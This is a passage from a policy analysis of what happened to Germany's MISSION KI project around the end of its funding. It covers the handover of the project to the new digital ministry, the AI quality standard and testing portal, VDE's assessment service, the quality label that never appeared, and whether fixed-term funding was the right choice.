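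acatech had a new funder but the same grant. In Germany a grant commits the federal government, whichever ministry manages it, so the reorganisation did not require a new agreement on the project's aims or money. In November 2025 the partners still gave the total as €32 million, according to VDE's *Prüfbare KI-Qualität* (2025), the German version of their release. On its project page, acatech names the BMDS as funder and describes the same three areas of work, with Khodabakhsh still in charge.

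acatech's page is a poor guide to what happened after the reorganisation. It still carries a quotation from Wissing as federal minister, and its newest news item dates from January 2024. acatech seems to have changed the funder's name but little else.

Other sources differed on which ministry they named. Germany's national contact point added MISSION KI to the OECD's policy list on 30 September 2025 and named the BMDV as the responsible organisation, almost five months after that ministry had lost its digital tasks. The entry still named the BMDV, and gave the status as "active", after an OECD analyst updated it on 25 December. In February 2026, VDE credited the BMDS with initiating the standard, although the BMDV had started that work in 2023.

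About 129 posts moved from the transport ministry to the BMDS, according to the Bundestag's *Ein Jahr Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), a government answer to questions from the Greens. The officials who supervised MISSION KI may have moved too and stayed in charge of it, but the government did not list individual tasks.

They would have worked under difficult conditions. Until the end of March 2026, the BMDS had no IT system of its own and relied on the other ministries. The Greens complained that delays had dominated its first year. The government replied that these were the usual difficulties of setting up a ministry and that it had overcome them.

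MISSION KI probably lost political attention as well. It had been a lever project in the Scholz government's digital strategy, and Wissing had promoted it in person. In his July budget speech, Wildberger made AI and its regulation one of six priorities, but he spoke about very large computing centres and lighter EU rules and did not mention MISSION KI. The omission alone is weak evidence, since a budget speech has little room for a €32 million project. The BMDS later organised its work around eight "breakthrough projects" of its own, and there is no known public statement by Wildberger in support of MISSION KI.

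### The last weeks

The partners presented the finished standard and the testing portal at the AI Quality & Governance Day in Berlin on 26 November 2025. Nora Dörr, VDE's project manager for MISSION KI, said the standard would particularly help start-ups and smaller companies, which have limited staff and money for bringing an AI system to market. VDE also expected companies to use their test reports when bidding for contracts, and public purchasers to compare AI products by the same criteria.

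This left about five weeks of funding. Companies had been able to prepare since October 2024, when acatech published the first version of the standard, but the portal was new. Its first users were likely to find faults and gaps just as the money to fix them ran out.

The Berlin exhibition was due to close on 21 December, and the project period ended that month. acatech then owed the government a final account of the grant, which the BMDS presumably had to check because it had taken over the project. The finance ministry's proposal for section 24 included a line for repaid grants, with no amount given. Any money acatech returned could go there.

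No final evaluation has come to light, though the ministry may have made one without publishing it.

### The standard, the label and the centres in 2026

The standard and the portal outlasted the project. According to the OECD entry, the portal's software is open source and available on GitHub, so anyone can copy it and develop it further. Neither VDE, in its November release, nor acatech, on its project page, named an organisation to maintain the standard or the portal after December.

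Little is known about how many companies use MISSION KI's standard. The OECD invites users of each tool in its catalogue to submit examples, and it lists none for the standard. This is weak evidence of low demand, because the finished version was new and few companies are likely to report their internal checks to the OECD.

VDE began to offer commercial help with assessments under the standard, which it advertises on its page *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems*, dated 10 February 2026. VDE starts with a workshop to analyse the customer's use case and prepare the analysis of protection needs. VDE and the customer then take turns working on the assessment and jointly document the results in a report. The first half-hour of advice is free, but VDE gives no price for the rest.

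This service is closer to consulting than to an independent test, because VDE co-wrote the criteria, helps the customer prepare the assessment and helps judge the result. Small companies may find this help useful, since they may never have assessed an AI system. For a buyer, though, the report is not equivalent to an outside examiner's verdict. It is unclear whether any other partner offers assessments specifically under this standard.

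The voluntary quality label seems never to have appeared. In November 2023, the plan was for the partners to develop uniform quality standards as the basis for a German AI label, according to the announcement on idw, a German news service for science. They completed the standards. The label would also have required someone to award it, check the companies that used it and withdraw it in cases of misuse.

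VDE's service is evidence that there is no label. VDE has awarded its own safety mark to electrical products for more than a hundred years and would be an obvious body to issue one for AI, but it offers customers a report instead. Neither acatech nor VDE has explained why the plans no longer include a label. The move to self-assessment is a likely reason, because buyers would have little trust in a label that companies award to themselves.

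It is less clear what happened to the two centres. There is no sign that the Berlin exhibition reopened elsewhere after its planned closing date. The Kaiserslautern centre was more likely to stay open because it was based at DFKI, which used it for its own research on testing medical AI and could continue that research with other funding. It is unclear whether the centre still advises companies, which was the work MISSION KI existed to support.

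From the outset, acatech had planned for others to take over the data search engine. It describes the project's data products as open source, tested in existing data spaces and designed for flexible use by other organisations. The Mobility Data Space, which acatech names as a test site, could keep using them. No information has been found about who runs the search engine now or whether the AI Founder Fellowship has accepted anyone since the funding ended.

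### Possible successors

Some federal plans for AI overlap with MISSION KI, but none is clearly its successor. The closest is the federal government's AI roadmap, part of the Hightech Agenda Deutschland. By 2030 the government wants four times as many AI start-ups as in 2025 and substantially more AI products from Germany. It also wants these products to make better use of excellent research, which was the purpose of the fellowship. The BMDS, four other federal ministries and the states share responsibility for the product goal. It is unclear whether the roadmap uses MISSION KI's standard, centres or contacts with companies.

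The BMDS has also started the Agentic AI Hub, a project that tests AI agents in public administration. It commissioned DigitalService GmbH, a federal software company, and agreed a budget of up to €500,000 for the pilot projects. The hub serves public authorities rather than companies and is far smaller than MISSION KI. In May 2026, the government was still considering whether any of the pilot money could pay for continuing or reusing the results.

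### The case for a fixed term

There are good reasons to end a project on schedule. Commitments for later years give a project security, but the Bundesrechnungshof pointed out in its report on the BMDS that they also tie up future budgets and limit a ministry's flexibility. If funding ends automatically, the ministry has to justify extending it. A permanent government-funded advice service would also compete with companies that sell the same help.

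The government could have extended MISSION KI briefly while it decided what to keep. It took this approach with the Mobilfunkinfrastrukturgesellschaft, a federal company that manages subsidies for mobile phone coverage. In 2024 the transport ministry had applied to dissolve the company at the end of 2025. The BMDS wanted to keep it open until the end of 2026 to find out whether it was still needed. The auditors recommended blocking at least part of the company's administrative budget until the BMDS showed that continuing was economical.

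The company's case is not exactly comparable to MISSION KI's, because the company still had approved projects to complete. But it shows that the BMDS could extend a body with a fixed end date despite the difficulties of its first year. No comparable review of MISSION KI has been found.

The argument for a fixed term is strong for the exhibition and the fellowship, because visitors and founders who have already taken part lose nothing when these close. It is much weaker for the quality standard, which becomes useful only if companies, customers and public purchasers continue to rely on it. When the AI Act or the catalogues behind the criteria change, someone has to revise the standard and tell users which version applies. If two companies adapt the open-source portal differently, a public purchaser also needs to know whether the two companies' reports are still comparable.

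This work would cost much less than MISSION KI did. VDE could do it because it writes technical standards and knows the criteria, but it would then be setting the rules for a service it sells. The Federal Office for Information Security has no such commercial interest and already publishes one of those catalogues. The BMDS could also give the task to another public body as part of its work on the AI Act. Ending the grant on time was reasonable, but acatech and the ministry should have publicly named a maintainer before the money ran out.
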